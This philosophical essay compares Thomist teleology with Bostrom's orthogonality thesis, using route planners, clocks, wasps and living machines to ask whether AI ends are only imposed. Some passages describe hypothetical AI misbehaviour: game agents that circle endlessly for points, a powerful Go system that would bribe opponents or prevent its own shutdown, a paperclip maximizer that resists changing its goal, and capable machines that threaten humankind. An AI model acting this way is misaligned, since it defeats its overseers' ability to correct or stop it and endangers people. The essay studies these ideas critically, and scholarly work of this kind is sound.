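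Cappelen and Dever note that the designer of an AI is sometimes another AI. Aquinas holds that whoever directs a thing to an end must know the end. If AI systems lack knowledge in his sense, an AI that designs another is one more instrument, and the end comes from the people who started the process. Those people may have intended something very general. In Cappelen and Dever's example of another bank program, a programmer first trains it to predict which borrowers will default, then to avoid the costliest defaults, and finally to improve the bank's overall finances. By the last stage the bank is doing well, but the programmer no longer knows which features of an application the program uses.

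Cappelen and Dever think it is incomplete to say that the program simply looks for loans that are good for the bank. A human adviser who described his method that way would be holding something back, they argue, because he must be looking for some more specific property, and the bank's health is only his reason for looking for it. They conclude that control over what the program tests for has, in an important sense, passed from the programmer to the program. A Thomist can accept this account and still trace the end to the bank, treating the unknown property as a means. But the program now has a settled tendency to pick out that property, and no person chose it. Whether the tendency belongs to the program itself depends on Aquinas's distinction between two ways of being directed.

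### The arrow and the stone

Aquinas distinguishes between things that direct themselves to an end and things that are directed by another in *Question Twenty-Two* of his disputed questions on truth, where he argues that all things tend to good, including things that know nothing. A man can direct himself to a place only because he knows where he is going. An arrow knows nothing, so an archer has to direct it.

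Sometimes a director drives a thing without giving it a form that would make the inclination its own. An arrow is directed this way, and Aquinas calls its inclination violent because the arrow is only led and contributes nothing. In other cases, a thing acquires from its director "some form by which such an inclination belongs to it." Aquinas's example is a heavy stone. Whoever gave the stone its heaviness inclined it to fall, but the stone falls naturally because the heaviness is now a principle within it. Aquinas says that such things in a way go to their ends themselves.

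Koons thinks an electron's power to repel other electrons counts as immanent teleology at a level far below life, because the power points toward a future result in which the electrons move apart.

The stone's end is its own, even though the stone did not choose it, does not know it, and got it from someone else. So two common observations about AI systems, that engineers gave them their goals and that they do not understand those goals, do not show that the goals are merely imposed.

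Aquinas also says that a thing directed by another is inclined to whatever the director intends. He needs this premise to show that all things tend to good, since God directs them and intends the good. When God gives a thing its form, that form can incline it only to what God intends. Human directors can fail to produce the inclination they intend, and training can miss its target as an archer can. If a trained model is like the stone, its tendency depends on the form it received, even if its trainers meant to give it a different one.

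### Timbers that build a ship

In *The Principles of Natural Science* Aquinas imagines a human maker doing for wood what God did for the stone. He first argues, as he does with the guitar player, that nature can act for an end without deliberating. He adds that nature seems to differ from art only in being inside the thing, so if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, nature would produce ships. He then describes nature as a divine art impressed on things, "as if the shipbuilder were able to give to timbers" the means to move themselves into the form of a ship.

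Aquinas's wording implies that no shipbuilder can give timbers the power to assemble themselves, though he does not explain here why not. It also implies that something with a maker can still have a nature, because self-assembling timbers would have a maker too.

Feser says that natural objects are not artifacts, so God is not their artificer. He objects to the kind of natural theology associated with William Paley, the English clergyman who compared living things to a watch, because it treats organisms as machines whose purposes God attached from outside. Gaine, in *God is an Artificer*, replies that Aquinas regularly called God an artificer and never denied him the title. Aquinas says that God stands to creatures as an artificer to his artifacts, and that natural things are in a certain way God's own artifacts. Human artificers work on existing material, but God makes the whole thing from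 nothing. Gaine argues that God can therefore give it a substantial form as well as an accidental one, and an intrinsic end as well as an extrinsic one.

Much of this dispute is about the word "artifact". Feser and Gaine both think that vines have intrinsic ends and human artifacts do not, and Gaine offers his reply partly as a clarification of Feser's position. But his reply does rule out one inference in the reconstructed argument. If natural things are God's artifacts and yet have ends of their own, then an AI system's being an artifact isn't enough to show that all its ends are imposed. The argument also needs a premise about what kind of ends human artificers can give to what they make.

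Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Aquinas holds both that natural things reach their ends through principles of their own and that a thing without knowledge reaches an end only if some intellect directs it. Barnes reconciles these seemingly conflicting claims by saying that God directs natural things through the inner principles he gives them. He describes a horizontal order, in which natural causes work toward their particular ends, inside a vertical order in which everything tends toward God. A maker can therefore achieve his purpose through a thing's own end.

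Trainers start with something already complete, so they don't do for a model what God does for a stone, which didn't exist before God gave it a stone's nature. SmartCredit began as a general neural network on ordinary hardware, and Cappelen and Dever remark that with other training data the same program could have learned to predict people's political affiliation or their favorite movies. Before training, it was no more inclined to credit scoring than timber is to being a ship.

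Aquinas himself contrasts God with human makers in *The Governance of Things in General*, a question of the *Summa theologiae*. He says that an arrow's flight and the regular behavior of natural things both show that someone is directing them. But creatures receive their natures from God, whereas what a human being impresses on natural things beyond their natures "involves violence." This text supports comparing a trained model to an arrow more directly than any other discussed here. Bread is an exception only because the baker produces a new nature instead of impressing something on an old one.

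### Clocks and hounds

Aquinas also discusses artifacts more complicated than the arrow in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, an article of the same *Summa*. He considers a hound that follows a stag to a place where the road divides in three. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons. He says that things moved by reason show the order of that reason even when they have none themselves, and gives as examples the arrow, clocks "and all engines put together by the art of man." Natural things stand to divine art as these artifacts stand to human art, so he attributes the hound's cleverness to God.

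Most clocks in Aquinas's time ran on water. Water flows downward regardless of human purposes, and the clockmaker arranges vessels so that the flow marks the hours. The arrangement lasts, and the clock keeps working after its maker leaves. Aquinas still groups the clock with the arrow as a thing that human reason moves. If he is right, a lasting inner structure that produces orderly behavior in the maker's absence does not by itself give an artifact an end of its own.

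This text alone cannot settle how to classify AI systems, because Aquinas is explaining where the order in a thing's behavior comes from, and he compares clocks with the hound, which does have a natural inclination. But he also treats it as a sign of natural inclination that all animals of one nature act in the same way. In *The Principles of Natural Science* he says that every swallow builds the same kind of nest, while human builders vary their houses. Two identical chips may do entirely different things if they hold different weights. By this sign, a model's behavior does not come from the nature of the chip.

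### What training leaves behind

There is still a good case for comparing a trained model to the stone. An archer only pushes an arrow, whereas training changes the model's weights, which go on producing the behavior for as long as the model exists. An arrow also follows one path from one bow, while a stone falls from wherever someone drops it. SmartCredit is more like the stone, because it can score Lucie even though her file was not in its training data. Aquinas's wording also supports the comparison, because he requires only "some form" by which the inclination belongs to the thing and does not say that it must be a substantial form.

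A Thomist also cannot dismiss the trained state simply because it is an accident. *Causal Powers as Accidents* quotes a passage in which Aquinas argues that a power of the soul must be an accident because it is not the soul's essence. Sight is such a power, yet it is natural to a dog.

Thomists reply that accidents of this kind follow from what the thing is. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, Aquinas says that a heavy or light body's motion to its place follows from its substantial form, as its other accidents do. Likewise, a dog can see because it is a dog, but being silicon does not give a chip the ability to predict loan defaults.

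The same contrast appears in a thought experiment of Aristotle's. If an axe were a natural body, being an axe would be its substance and its soul, and without this it would be an axe only in name. *As It Is, It Is an Ax* (Sirridge, 1997) shows that Aquinas read the next line as a contrast with real axes, whose underlying substance remains when they lose their form. Sirridge thinks this is an ingenious misreading of Aristotle, but it is good evidence of what Aquinas believed about axes. For him, a stone that lost the nature from which its heaviness follows would presumably no longer be a stone, whereas a chip that loses its model weights is still a chip.

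Ordinary artifacts share the stone's other advantages, which weakens the comparison. A thermostat brings a room to the same temperature from any starting point, and may do so for decades after its designer has died. Koons's account of powers leads to the same problem. He says that if a thing has the power to produce a certain result in certain circumstances, producing it is one of the thing's natural functions. A dishwasher reliably produces clean dishes when somebody loads it and switches it on, yet he counts its end as external. He must therefore think that the pump, water and detergent have powers of their own but the dishwasher as a whole does not. A defender of the stone comparison would have to show that a trained network, unlike a dishwasher, has its powers as a whole, which leads back to the dispute about substantial form.

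The arrow is not a good match either, since training does leave a form behind. Aquinas has a better example in *On the Power of God*. He says art can give an axe sharpness as a permanent form, but cannot give it the power of the art itself in that way "unless it were endowed with intelligence." The craftsman's power is in the axe only while he wields it, and Aquinas compares that power to colors in the air. The sharpness stays when he puts the axe down, and it makes the axe good for cutting without inclining it to cut one thing rather than another.

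A model's weights, like an axe's sharpness, are permanent and come from art, but they determine much more of the work. A sharp axe cuts whatever its owner swings it at. A model that writes software also works out the steps, which looks like part of the craftsman's skill. Anyone who accepts Aquinas's condition and thinks the model really has the skill should conclude that it has intelligence. A Thomist who denies that machines have intellect must instead regard the weights as a very elaborate kind of sharpness. This view is more consistent with the rest of Aquinas, but it becomes harder to believe as models do more of the work that once showed a craftsman's skill.

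On balance, a trained model is most like a clock under Aquinas's principles. Both have a lasting accidental form that uses the natural powers of their materials for someone else's purpose. The model's end therefore remains imposed, even though the structure that produces its behavior is inside it. That structure can also work against the purpose, as when a clock runs fast until someone adjusts it.

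### Whose good is it?

Whether an end is intrinsic may be more than one question. Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, finds four things that scholars have meant by calling Aristotle's teleology intrinsic: that the good a thing seeks is immanent and specific to its kind, that reaching it has value in itself, that the thing is its own beneficiary, or that the cause of its movement lies within it. A knife's end is not intrinsic in the second or third sense, because sharpness is good for the person who uses the knife, not for the knife.

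The condition a trained model comes closest to meeting is having the cause within it, since its weights do much to determine what it does. It does not obviously meet any of the others. Lauzon also argues that Aristotle recognized cases between the strictly intrinsic and the strictly extrinsic, both in crafts and in nature, so a follower of Aristotle could place trained models somewhere in the middle. That is harder to do with Aquinas's division between the arrow and the stone, although his permanently sharp axe already fits neither side very well.

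Trained animals show what a model would need beyond an imposed end. Cappelen and Dever mention wasps that people train to detect TNT by lacing it with sugar. The wasps learn to fly toward the smell to get sugar, while the trainers want to find explosives. The imposed end works only because the wasps already have an end of their own, and they benefit when they achieve it.

Training can go further with human beings. A harpist's skill is an accident, and she may owe it entirely to a teacher. But it develops powers that she has by nature, and she can make the music her own aim, so the teacher does not merely drive her as an archer drives an arrow. A model differs from both the wasp and the harpist at the start of training. The wasp was hungry and the harpist could already hear and move her fingers, but the chip had no appetite or natural ability for training to build on. Sugar fed the wasp, but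 a low error score does not feed the network or satisfy anything in it. The training program uses SmartCredit's error score to work out how to change the weights.

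## Does having only imposed ends amount to orthogonality?

A clock tells the time because a clockmaker arranged it to. If a trained model is like a clock, its ends come from the people who train and use it, and it is tempting to add that they could have given it any other end instead. The full argument has four steps:

1. An artifact has only imposed ends.
2. AI systems are artifacts.
3. Nothing in an artifact's capability settles which end people give it.
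4. So almost any capability can go with almost any end.

Feser and Fourie give versions of the first two steps, and Tabaczek agrees that AI systems are artifacts. The conclusion depends mostly on step 3, and the main arguments for that step come from the AI literature.

Orthogonality does not follow from step 1, because where a thing's ends come from doesn't determine which ends its abilities allow it to serve. A pillow, for example, has no end of its own that favors sleep over carpentry, but it is too soft to drive a nail.

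The word "settles" makes step 3 look safer than it is. Step 3 is true of knives in a weak sense, since a knife's sharpness doesn't settle whether someone will cut bread or rope with it. But sharpness suits a knife to little besides cutting, so it doesn't follow that a knife can serve almost any end. Step 4 follows only if an artifact's capability is compatible with nearly every end, and most artifacts fail this condition. A general-purpose computer comes much closer to meeting it because it is general-purpose, not because it is an artifact.

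Some people accept something like step 1 but reject the conclusion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls AI systems "allotelic," meaning that their goals come from others, and holds that a language model can at best form goals subordinate to the one its user supplies. Yet the paper denies that orthogonality applies to language models, because they learn what people value and what people know from the same texts. Conversely, someone who thought that machines have ends of their own could still accept Bostrom's thesis, since it covers all possible agents.

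### A route planner and a music box

Step 3 is most plausible for a machine like a route planner. Suppose a program has a map with three routes from a suburb to the city center.

| Route | Time | Tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 40 minutes | $0 |
| Bridge | 25 minutes | $3 |
| Tunnel, then bridge | 55 minutes | $9 |

The program lists the routes, scores each one and returns the route with the highest score. If the score is negative travel time, the routes score −40, −25 and −55, and the program returns the bridge. If the company that runs the toll roads then buys the program and changes one line to make the score the total toll, the routes score 0, 3 and 9, and the program sends drivers through the tunnel and then over the bridge. The map, the listing and the comparison stay the same. A more accurate map or a faster chip would improve the program equally at saving drivers time and at maximizing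 the tolls they pay.

This is almost exactly what step 3 requires, but it only works if the program can list every route, and a real road network has far too many. One common shortcut is to drop an unfinished route once it has taken longer than the best finished one, since adding more road never shortens a trip. The matching rule for tolls would drop an unfinished route that has collected less than the best finished one. That rule would wrongly drop the most lucrative route at the tunnel entrance, where it has collected nothing and the bridge route already stands at $3. The toll company needs a different shortcut, such as dropping a route only when the highest tolls it could still collect would not bring it past the best total. So part of a fast planner's skill is specific to its goal and has to be replaced when the goal changes.

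In a music box, skill and goal are even harder to separate. The pins on the cylinder enable it to play and also determine what it plays, so nobody can change the tune without changing the cylinder. The music box has only an imposed end, but its capability determines what that end is.

The music box is a counterexample to step 3 if that step is about what people can do with a finished artifact. It isn't a counterexample to Bostrom's thesis, which is about which pairs of ability and goal are possible, because a craftsman can make a second box, just as good, that plays another tune. The argument therefore needs a more careful version of step 3, which claims that for almost any end, there could be an equally capable artifact with that end.

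Training offers some evidence for the careful version. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a system's weights to raise a numerical reward that engineers specify. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that engineers can train a system to excel at raising more or less any reward, with some exceptions, such as rewards that come too rarely to learn from. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to maximize something as simple as a video-game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, which shows considerable skill at pursuing a pointless goal.

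*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues the opposite by generalizing the problem of shortcuts. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, chess has some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than any computer could examine, and the real world has even more possibilities. Any workable intelligence therefore needs filters that pick out what is relevant before it calculates, and the paper identifies those filters with values. Language models get theirs from human writing. According to the paper, a model planning a paperclip factory has no chance of proposing human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

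The paper is right that a filter suited to one goal can be useless for another, as the toll company found, but "no chance at all" is too strong. The other goal may still have an equally good filter. The paperclip example is about what models trained on ordinary human writing will tend to do, whereas Bostrom asks what an equally capable system could do if it came about differently.

### Armstrong's oracle

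In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, then states it more exactly. Much as Bostrom does, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any other final goal.

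His best argument for this generalizes the route planner. If someone built an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, anyone could connect it to a less able system with any goal. The less able system would query the oracle about the consequences of each option and take the one that best serves its goal. Together they would make a superintelligence with that goal. A critic who denies this has to hold that only systems with certain goals can predict well, and that a system would lose this skill if its goal changed.

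That would be a strange fact about prediction. But the argument assumes that the less able system can think of the right options to ask about. If the system never thinks of the best plan, an oracle that only answers questions won't supply it. Thinking of good plans is the part of the skill that the shortcuts made specific to a goal.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. The first is convergence, where every superintelligence that people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He has a good reply to this: designers who wanted some other goal would know about the danger and work to prevent it. The second is incompleteness, where no superintelligence that people design could have goals from certain large categories. Armstrong admits that his reply is weaker against incompleteness, which alone would make step 4 false.

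### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, and the four-step argument uses "capability" in the same sense. Thomists usually mean something else by intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) responds to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who think that AI already has general intelligence. By this they mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Feser objects that a list of tasks cannot define intelligence, any more than "yellow metal" can define gold, since pyrite would also qualify. He says that ability in mathematics and language follows from human intelligence, just as being clear and liquid follows from what water is. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is a set of connected capacities for forming abstract concepts, combining them into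 propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

Feser denies that machines have any of this. A computer responds to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, so better programs only produce a more convincing simulation. He compares AI developers to stage magicians, who may improve their tricks without getting closer to real magic.

If "intelligence" had Feser's meaning throughout, the orthogonality thesis would apply only to beings with an intellect, not to machines. Aquinas rejects the thesis for such beings because he thinks every will has the same final end. A Thomist can accept step 4 only if "capability" means skill at getting results. Calling this skill "means-ends reasoning" credits machines with too much, because Aquinas considers choosing means an act of reason, and he denied that a hound reasons when it picks the right road.

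Bostrom's side can give up the word "intelligence" without losing anything. Armstrong says that "efficiency" would be a better term, and treats "superintelligence" as another name for a superefficient algorithm. AI researchers have used "intelligence" in an undemanding sense from the start. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on AI and human intelligence, quotes John McCarthy, the computer scientist who organized the 1956 workshop that launched the field. McCarthy's aim was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, which leaves open what goes on inside the machine.

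Setting the word aside, the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Feser would presumably also answer that no amount of skill at chess would make it do so, since he regards chess programs as mere mimicry.

### Could a mere artifact become very capable?

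A Thomist might accept all this but reply that the question will never matter, because a thing without an intellect cannot become very capable. Step 4 would then be true of route planners and chess programs, but we could conclude nothing from it about a machine that could run a company or a war. Costa, writing as The Respectable Thomist, comes close to this reply when he says that reason can discern mathematical and physical laws but AI cannot.

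On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as even more astonishing than the other major result Alpöge announced that day. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

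According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in an easier area of mathematics and steered the search toward one where combining two ideas looked possible. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. Because Alpöge did much of the steering, a Thomist could still say that the understanding was his, much as Aquinas traced a talking statue's answers to some other intellect.

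This explanation is hard to extend to the whole proof, however, because nobody seems to have the whole proof in mind. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop." There was also no earlier proof for Claude to imitate. A correct proof that no one grasps illustrates the Thomist's distinction between skill and understanding, but it also shows how far skill can go without understanding. This is a problem for the capability reply, which works only if skill without understanding reaches its limit early.

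Feser's comparison with stage magic also fails here. A magician who pretends to saw a woman in half doesn't cut her, but a program that only simulates mathematics can produce a real proof. Feser can still deny that the program understood anything, because his argument is about how computers work, not what they can produce. Orthogonality is a claim about the kind of capability that one reader described in a comment under Feser's post. If computers made revolutionary mathematical discoveries without human aid, the reader said, the consequences would be massive whether or not the computers were really intelligent.

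A more cautious version of the reply limits AI's success to certain subjects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls mathematics a "closed-world domain" and argues that extra computing power helps much less with people, markets or the weather, where the information needed for good predictions often doesn't exist. That may be true, but missing information limits human experts too, and it has nothing to do with whether a machine has an intellect. If the lack of an intellect did limit what artifacts can do, a Thomist should have expected the limit to appear in mathematics, which deals in universals. The capability reply is therefore weak, and a Thomist who says that machines have no intellect should still expect some of them to be very capable.

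### Goals and functions

"Final goal" also means different things in the two doctrines. For Bostrom, a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In a summary of the paper on superintelligence, Dung contrasts final goals with money, which people want for what it can buy. A bed's end is sleep, but this end is only a function, since the bed doesn't pursue anything. People can give artifacts almost any function, but it doesn't follow that an artifact could have almost any final goal, because it might have none.

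Armstrong offers an informal test that would close the gap. He proposes that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. A bed fails this test, but a self-driving car passes if it keeps finding new ways to reach the tunnel when roads close.

A stone also passes Armstrong's test, since it ends up on the ground wherever someone drops it. This is a problem for Armstrong because few AI researchers would say that a stone has a goal. A Thomist has less trouble with the result, since Aquinas already says that stones have an inclination to fall. But the test shows only what a system's behavior tends toward, not whether the tendency belongs to the thing or comes from someone else, which is the Thomist's question.

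That is enough to state the argument, as long as "end" means the same thing in every step. Suppose the toll company's version of the planner reaches ordinary drivers by mistake, under the label "fastest route." Judged by what drivers use it for, its function is to save time, but it tends to choose routes with high tolls. A Thomist could call either saving time or maximizing tolls its imposed end, while Bostrom would be interested only in the tolls. Steps 1 and 3 therefore have to be about the objective that guides a system's behavior. This makes step 1 harder to establish, because a maker's intention no longer guarantees that the system has the intended end.

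The word "final" needs a similar adjustment. Aquinas thinks artifacts exist for the sake of people, so he would regard the planner's objective as a means to the company's income, and the income as a means to something else. Within the program, however, the toll total comes last, because the program compares routes for the sake of the total and doesn't use the total to compute any further score. A Thomist can call the total a final goal in this limited sense, which is the only sense available to step 4.

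### Orthogonality without Hume

Hume's theory of motivation would be the easiest way to defend the orthogonality thesis, but a Thomist can't use it because Aquinas thought the will responds to what the intellect understands as good. Bostrom offers three alternatives, some of which fit the Thomist's view of machines better than others.

The idea of overriding standing desires fits an obsessed person better than a machine, which on the Thomist account has no desires of its own. A system too alien to have beliefs or desires sounds closer to the Thomist's view, but Bostrom is asking about functional counterparts of beliefs and desires, which many machines have. The route planner's map, for example, works roughly like a belief, and its score roughly like a desire.

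The Thomist view best fits Bostrom's suggestion that a system could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring beliefs that motivate by themselves. For Aquinas, such a belief would involve understanding something as good, which only an intellect can do. A Thomist therefore makes the stronger claim that a machine cannot have such beliefs, however skillful it becomes, whereas Bostrom needs to claim only that great intelligence might not bring them.

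Thomists can therefore reach a form of orthogonality for machines from a theory of motivation that Hume would have rejected. This helps step 3 by removing one thing that might have tied capability to good ends, since a machine that cannot understand the good cannot be moved by it. But capability may be tied to ends in other ways. The planner's shortcuts, for example, were specific to its goal and involved no understanding of the good.

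### Possible, easy and likely

In step 4, a capability "can" go with almost any end, and the strength of the conclusion depends on that word. Bostrom limits it to logical possibility in his footnote, where he also warns that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part." He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with humanlike values.

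Talk of artifacts tends to hide this difference. A carpenter who sets out to make a bed usually gets one, and the phrase "imposed end" suggests that somebody succeeded in imposing it. Bostrom treats such success as conditional. He says that if designers can engineer a system to stably pursue the goal they set, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Step 1 does not show that designers can do this.

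The thesis is also not a claim about probabilities. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts it, being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or have any other particular final goal. Someone who knows only that a machine is capable therefore shouldn't conclude that it is benevolent, or that its goal is a random draw from all possible goals. Companies build machines that they expect people to want, which may make some goals far more common than others among the systems that exist.

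### Does wide capability stay neutral?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They doubt it for general intelligence, which also includes the ability to ask whether a problem is the right one. While a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realize that winning isn't the point.

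Müller and Cannon apply this to an imaginary, much more powerful version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine suppose it could work out that it might win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so widely about its situation could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to allow the first kind of reasoning and rule out the second. If they are right, the ability to question ends would be part of a system's capability, so step 3 holds for a route planner but may fail for the very capable systems that make the thesis worth discussing.

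Dung replies that they have confused an ability with a motive. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning, and might be able to reconsider its goals, without having any reason to change them. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to change that goal, since if they did, they might end up playing for the other side. Likewise, a machine whose only final goal is paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if it came to care about something else.

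This answers Müller and Cannon if the machine has one fixed goal that motivates everything it does. People don't seem to be like that, and they sometimes revise their goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. A Thomist would instead say that people can judge their goals because they already desire the good in general and can ask whether a particular goal serves it.

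In *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, an essay developed with Claude's help, Smith accepts orthogonality as a claim about what is possible but doubts that imposed ends will stay in place as machines become more capable. A system has to judge its options against a standard to carry out a task, and it has to judge the standard itself to ask whether the task is worth doing. Smith thinks these are the same operation applied to different things, so to keep those ends in place, engineers would have to build an excellent general evaluator that fails only at judging its own standard.

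Aquinas's account of the will suggests the reply that judging a standard requires a further standard. The toll company could let its planner weigh tolls against drivers' time, but somebody would have to tell it how many dollars an hour is worth. If the planner could also adjust that figure, it would need some measure of which adjustments were improvements. However many standards the company added, the last would come from outside the planner, because on Aquinas's view only a being that understands goodness in general has a standard that nobody else had to choose for it. If so, a machine could examine its imposed ends as thoroughly as Smith imagines and still have no end of its own.

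The reply defends step 1 better than step 3. A language model picks up many standards from human writing without anyone choosing them one by one. They all come from outside the model, as a Thomist would expect. But if a system can become widely capable only by learning from such writing or something like it, its capability will bring leanings toward some ends and away from others. The toll company may find that a planner able to understand traffic reports, weather and drivers' complaints is also harder to turn against drivers.

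According to Dung, a critic who wanted to refute the orthogonality thesis on these grounds would have to show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having, or learning, certain abilities. Engineers can train a system on almost any reward to play a video game well, but Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce a system that handles the full range of complex real-world tasks. Knowing that the system is an artifact doesn't help settle this question, because the answer depends on how such abilities develop.

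## What would follow if a built system did have a substantial form?

If Rota (2004) reads Aquinas correctly, people can make some things that have substantial forms, and a future machine might be one of them. The first step of the argument for orthogonality, that an artifact has only imposed ends, would not hold for that machine. But having a substantial form doesn't make a thing's ends good. Wolves and human beings both have substantial forms, and Aquinas thinks only human beings can aim at goodness as such.

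### A machine with an animal's form

The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* imagines a rocket full of self-replicating robots on a decades-long mission to bring a mineral-rich asteroid back to Earth for mining. A queen builds the workers and can build new queens, which stay in the asteroid belt, found their own colonies and adapt their design to conditions there. The essay compares the robots to an ant colony, which can thrive or fail to thrive, and suggests that such machines might cross from artifice to nature.

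Neither copying itself nor working unsupervised shows that a machine has a substantial form. If each robot did have one, though, it would have ends of its own. According to the same essay, a living thing is oriented toward continuing, growing and reproducing its own kind of life, so the robots' own ends would be to keep themselves going and to found colonies. Bringing home the asteroid would be an additional, imposed end.

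The philosopher Brian Cutter gives an example much like the magician's frog in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*. Scientists make a dog in a laboratory only so that its ears will flop about cutely, but its ears still have the function of hearing.

The scientists also could not change what is good for the dog by wanting something else. Feser (2014) explains that for Aquinas, what is good for human beings follows from human nature, so even God could not change it, any more than he could make two and two equal five. By the same reasoning, God could have created a different animal, but not a dog for which deafness was good. A company that built a living machine might choose its nature, but not what would be good for a machine with that nature.

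Whether this contradicts the orthogonality thesis depends on which natures are possible. A particular living machine could not have just any end, but Bostrom could reply that for almost any goal, there could be a creature whose nature includes it. A Thomist can still object to some of his examples. If every living thing tends toward its own continuation, no living machine could have counting grains of sand as its only end, whereas Bostrom allows for agents that place no final value on their own survival. It is harder to rule out a creature that counts sand because counting somehow helps it to live, as building nests helps swallows.

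The difference would matter most to the machine's owners. They can give an artifact a new objective without harming it, because nothing is good or bad for the artifact itself. A forklift that cannot move is a bad forklift, but it has not been harmed. A living machine would have its own tendencies, which the owners would have to work with, as the trainers of the explosive-detecting wasps worked with hunger. They could also harm it. The theologian Jean Porter, whom The New Atlantis quotes, finds something perverse in breeding cattle with so much muscle that they cannot walk.

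None of this would make the machine moral. If a wolf became cleverer, it would catch more sheep without caring any more about the shepherd. The food it pursues is a real good, but only for the wolf. A very capable machine with a nature of this kind might treat people as the wolf treats sheep, and Andy Mullins, who works from Thomist premises, finds no metaphysical obstacle to a non-rational AI threatening humankind. So the Thomist and Bostrom would disagree about why the machine had its goals, but they could agree that making it more capable would not make those goals more benevolent.

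### A machine with an intellect

A rational form would change much more. An essay in Public Discourse (2024) uses Aquinas's account of angels to ask what a mind is. It argues that every mind has a will, and that intelligent creatures set their own goals rather than simply receiving them.

If the toll company's route planner had an intellect, it could judge for itself how much an hour of a driver's time is worth in dollars. It could also ask whether collecting tolls was worth doing at all, and accept or refuse the company's objective.

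The usual Thomist objection to orthogonality would apply to this planner, since its will would have the same final end as every other will. Gonçalo Costa, writing as The Respectable Thomist in 2026, concludes that a superior machine intellect would never exterminate humanity. He relies on the scholastic principle that nobody wants what they do not first know, so the intellect has to judge what is good before the will can pursue it. He says exterminating humanity is so plainly evil that a healthy person sees it without argument. His second reason not to worry is that he thinks no such machine can exist.

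John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) uses the name "motivating belief objection" for the general version of this argument, on which some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them. Costa needs a stronger premise, because a belief can motivate someone without outweighing their other motives. He partly recognizes this when he says that the will follows the intellect as long as the passions do not dominate.

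A machine could fail to meet that condition even though it has no hunger or anger to distract it. Aquinas allows that both human beings and angels can choose badly. In a passage that Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* quotes, he says that an angel, whose intellect no passion can bind, may still judge wrongly by leaving something out of consideration. A machine might likewise know that killing people is evil and still not consider this when deciding how to end an epidemic. In the same discussion, Aquinas says that only a will whose nature is the sovereign goodness itself cannot go wrong, and no machine could have a will like that.

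Costa also argues that anyone who rejects his conclusion seems to imply that Hitler reasoned well from false premises. This does not follow, because mass murder can be contrary to reason even though beings with reason, such as Hitler, sometimes commit it. Costa does give some grounds for expecting better of a machine with an intellect than of a clever wolf, since the machine could recognize that it had done wrong and change course, but he does not show that it would be safe.

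Even a machine that had an intellect and behaved perfectly would not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which requires only that at least one agent be possible for each combination of skill and goal. A system without an intellect might be just as skillful and have a terrible goal, unless great skill requires an intellect. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that requirement hard to believe.

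### Why no bodily process can produce an intellect

Costa asserts without argument that inert matter can never acquire an intellectual soul. Aquinas argues for a closely related claim in the second book of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, where he asks whether parents pass on the human soul through semen. His main premise is that a thing comes into being in a way that matches how it operates. Digestion and sensation need bodily organs, so these powers can come into being along with a body. He thinks understanding uses no bodily organ, so forming a body cannot produce the power to understand.

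He gives further arguments for this. When a natural process transforms matter, the resulting form depends on that matter to exist, but an intellect does not depend on matter. No cause can produce an effect that surpasses its whole kind, so semen, which works only through bodily powers such as heat, cannot produce an intellect. And if generating the body caused the soul to exist, destroying the body would end it, but Aquinas holds that the soul survives death.

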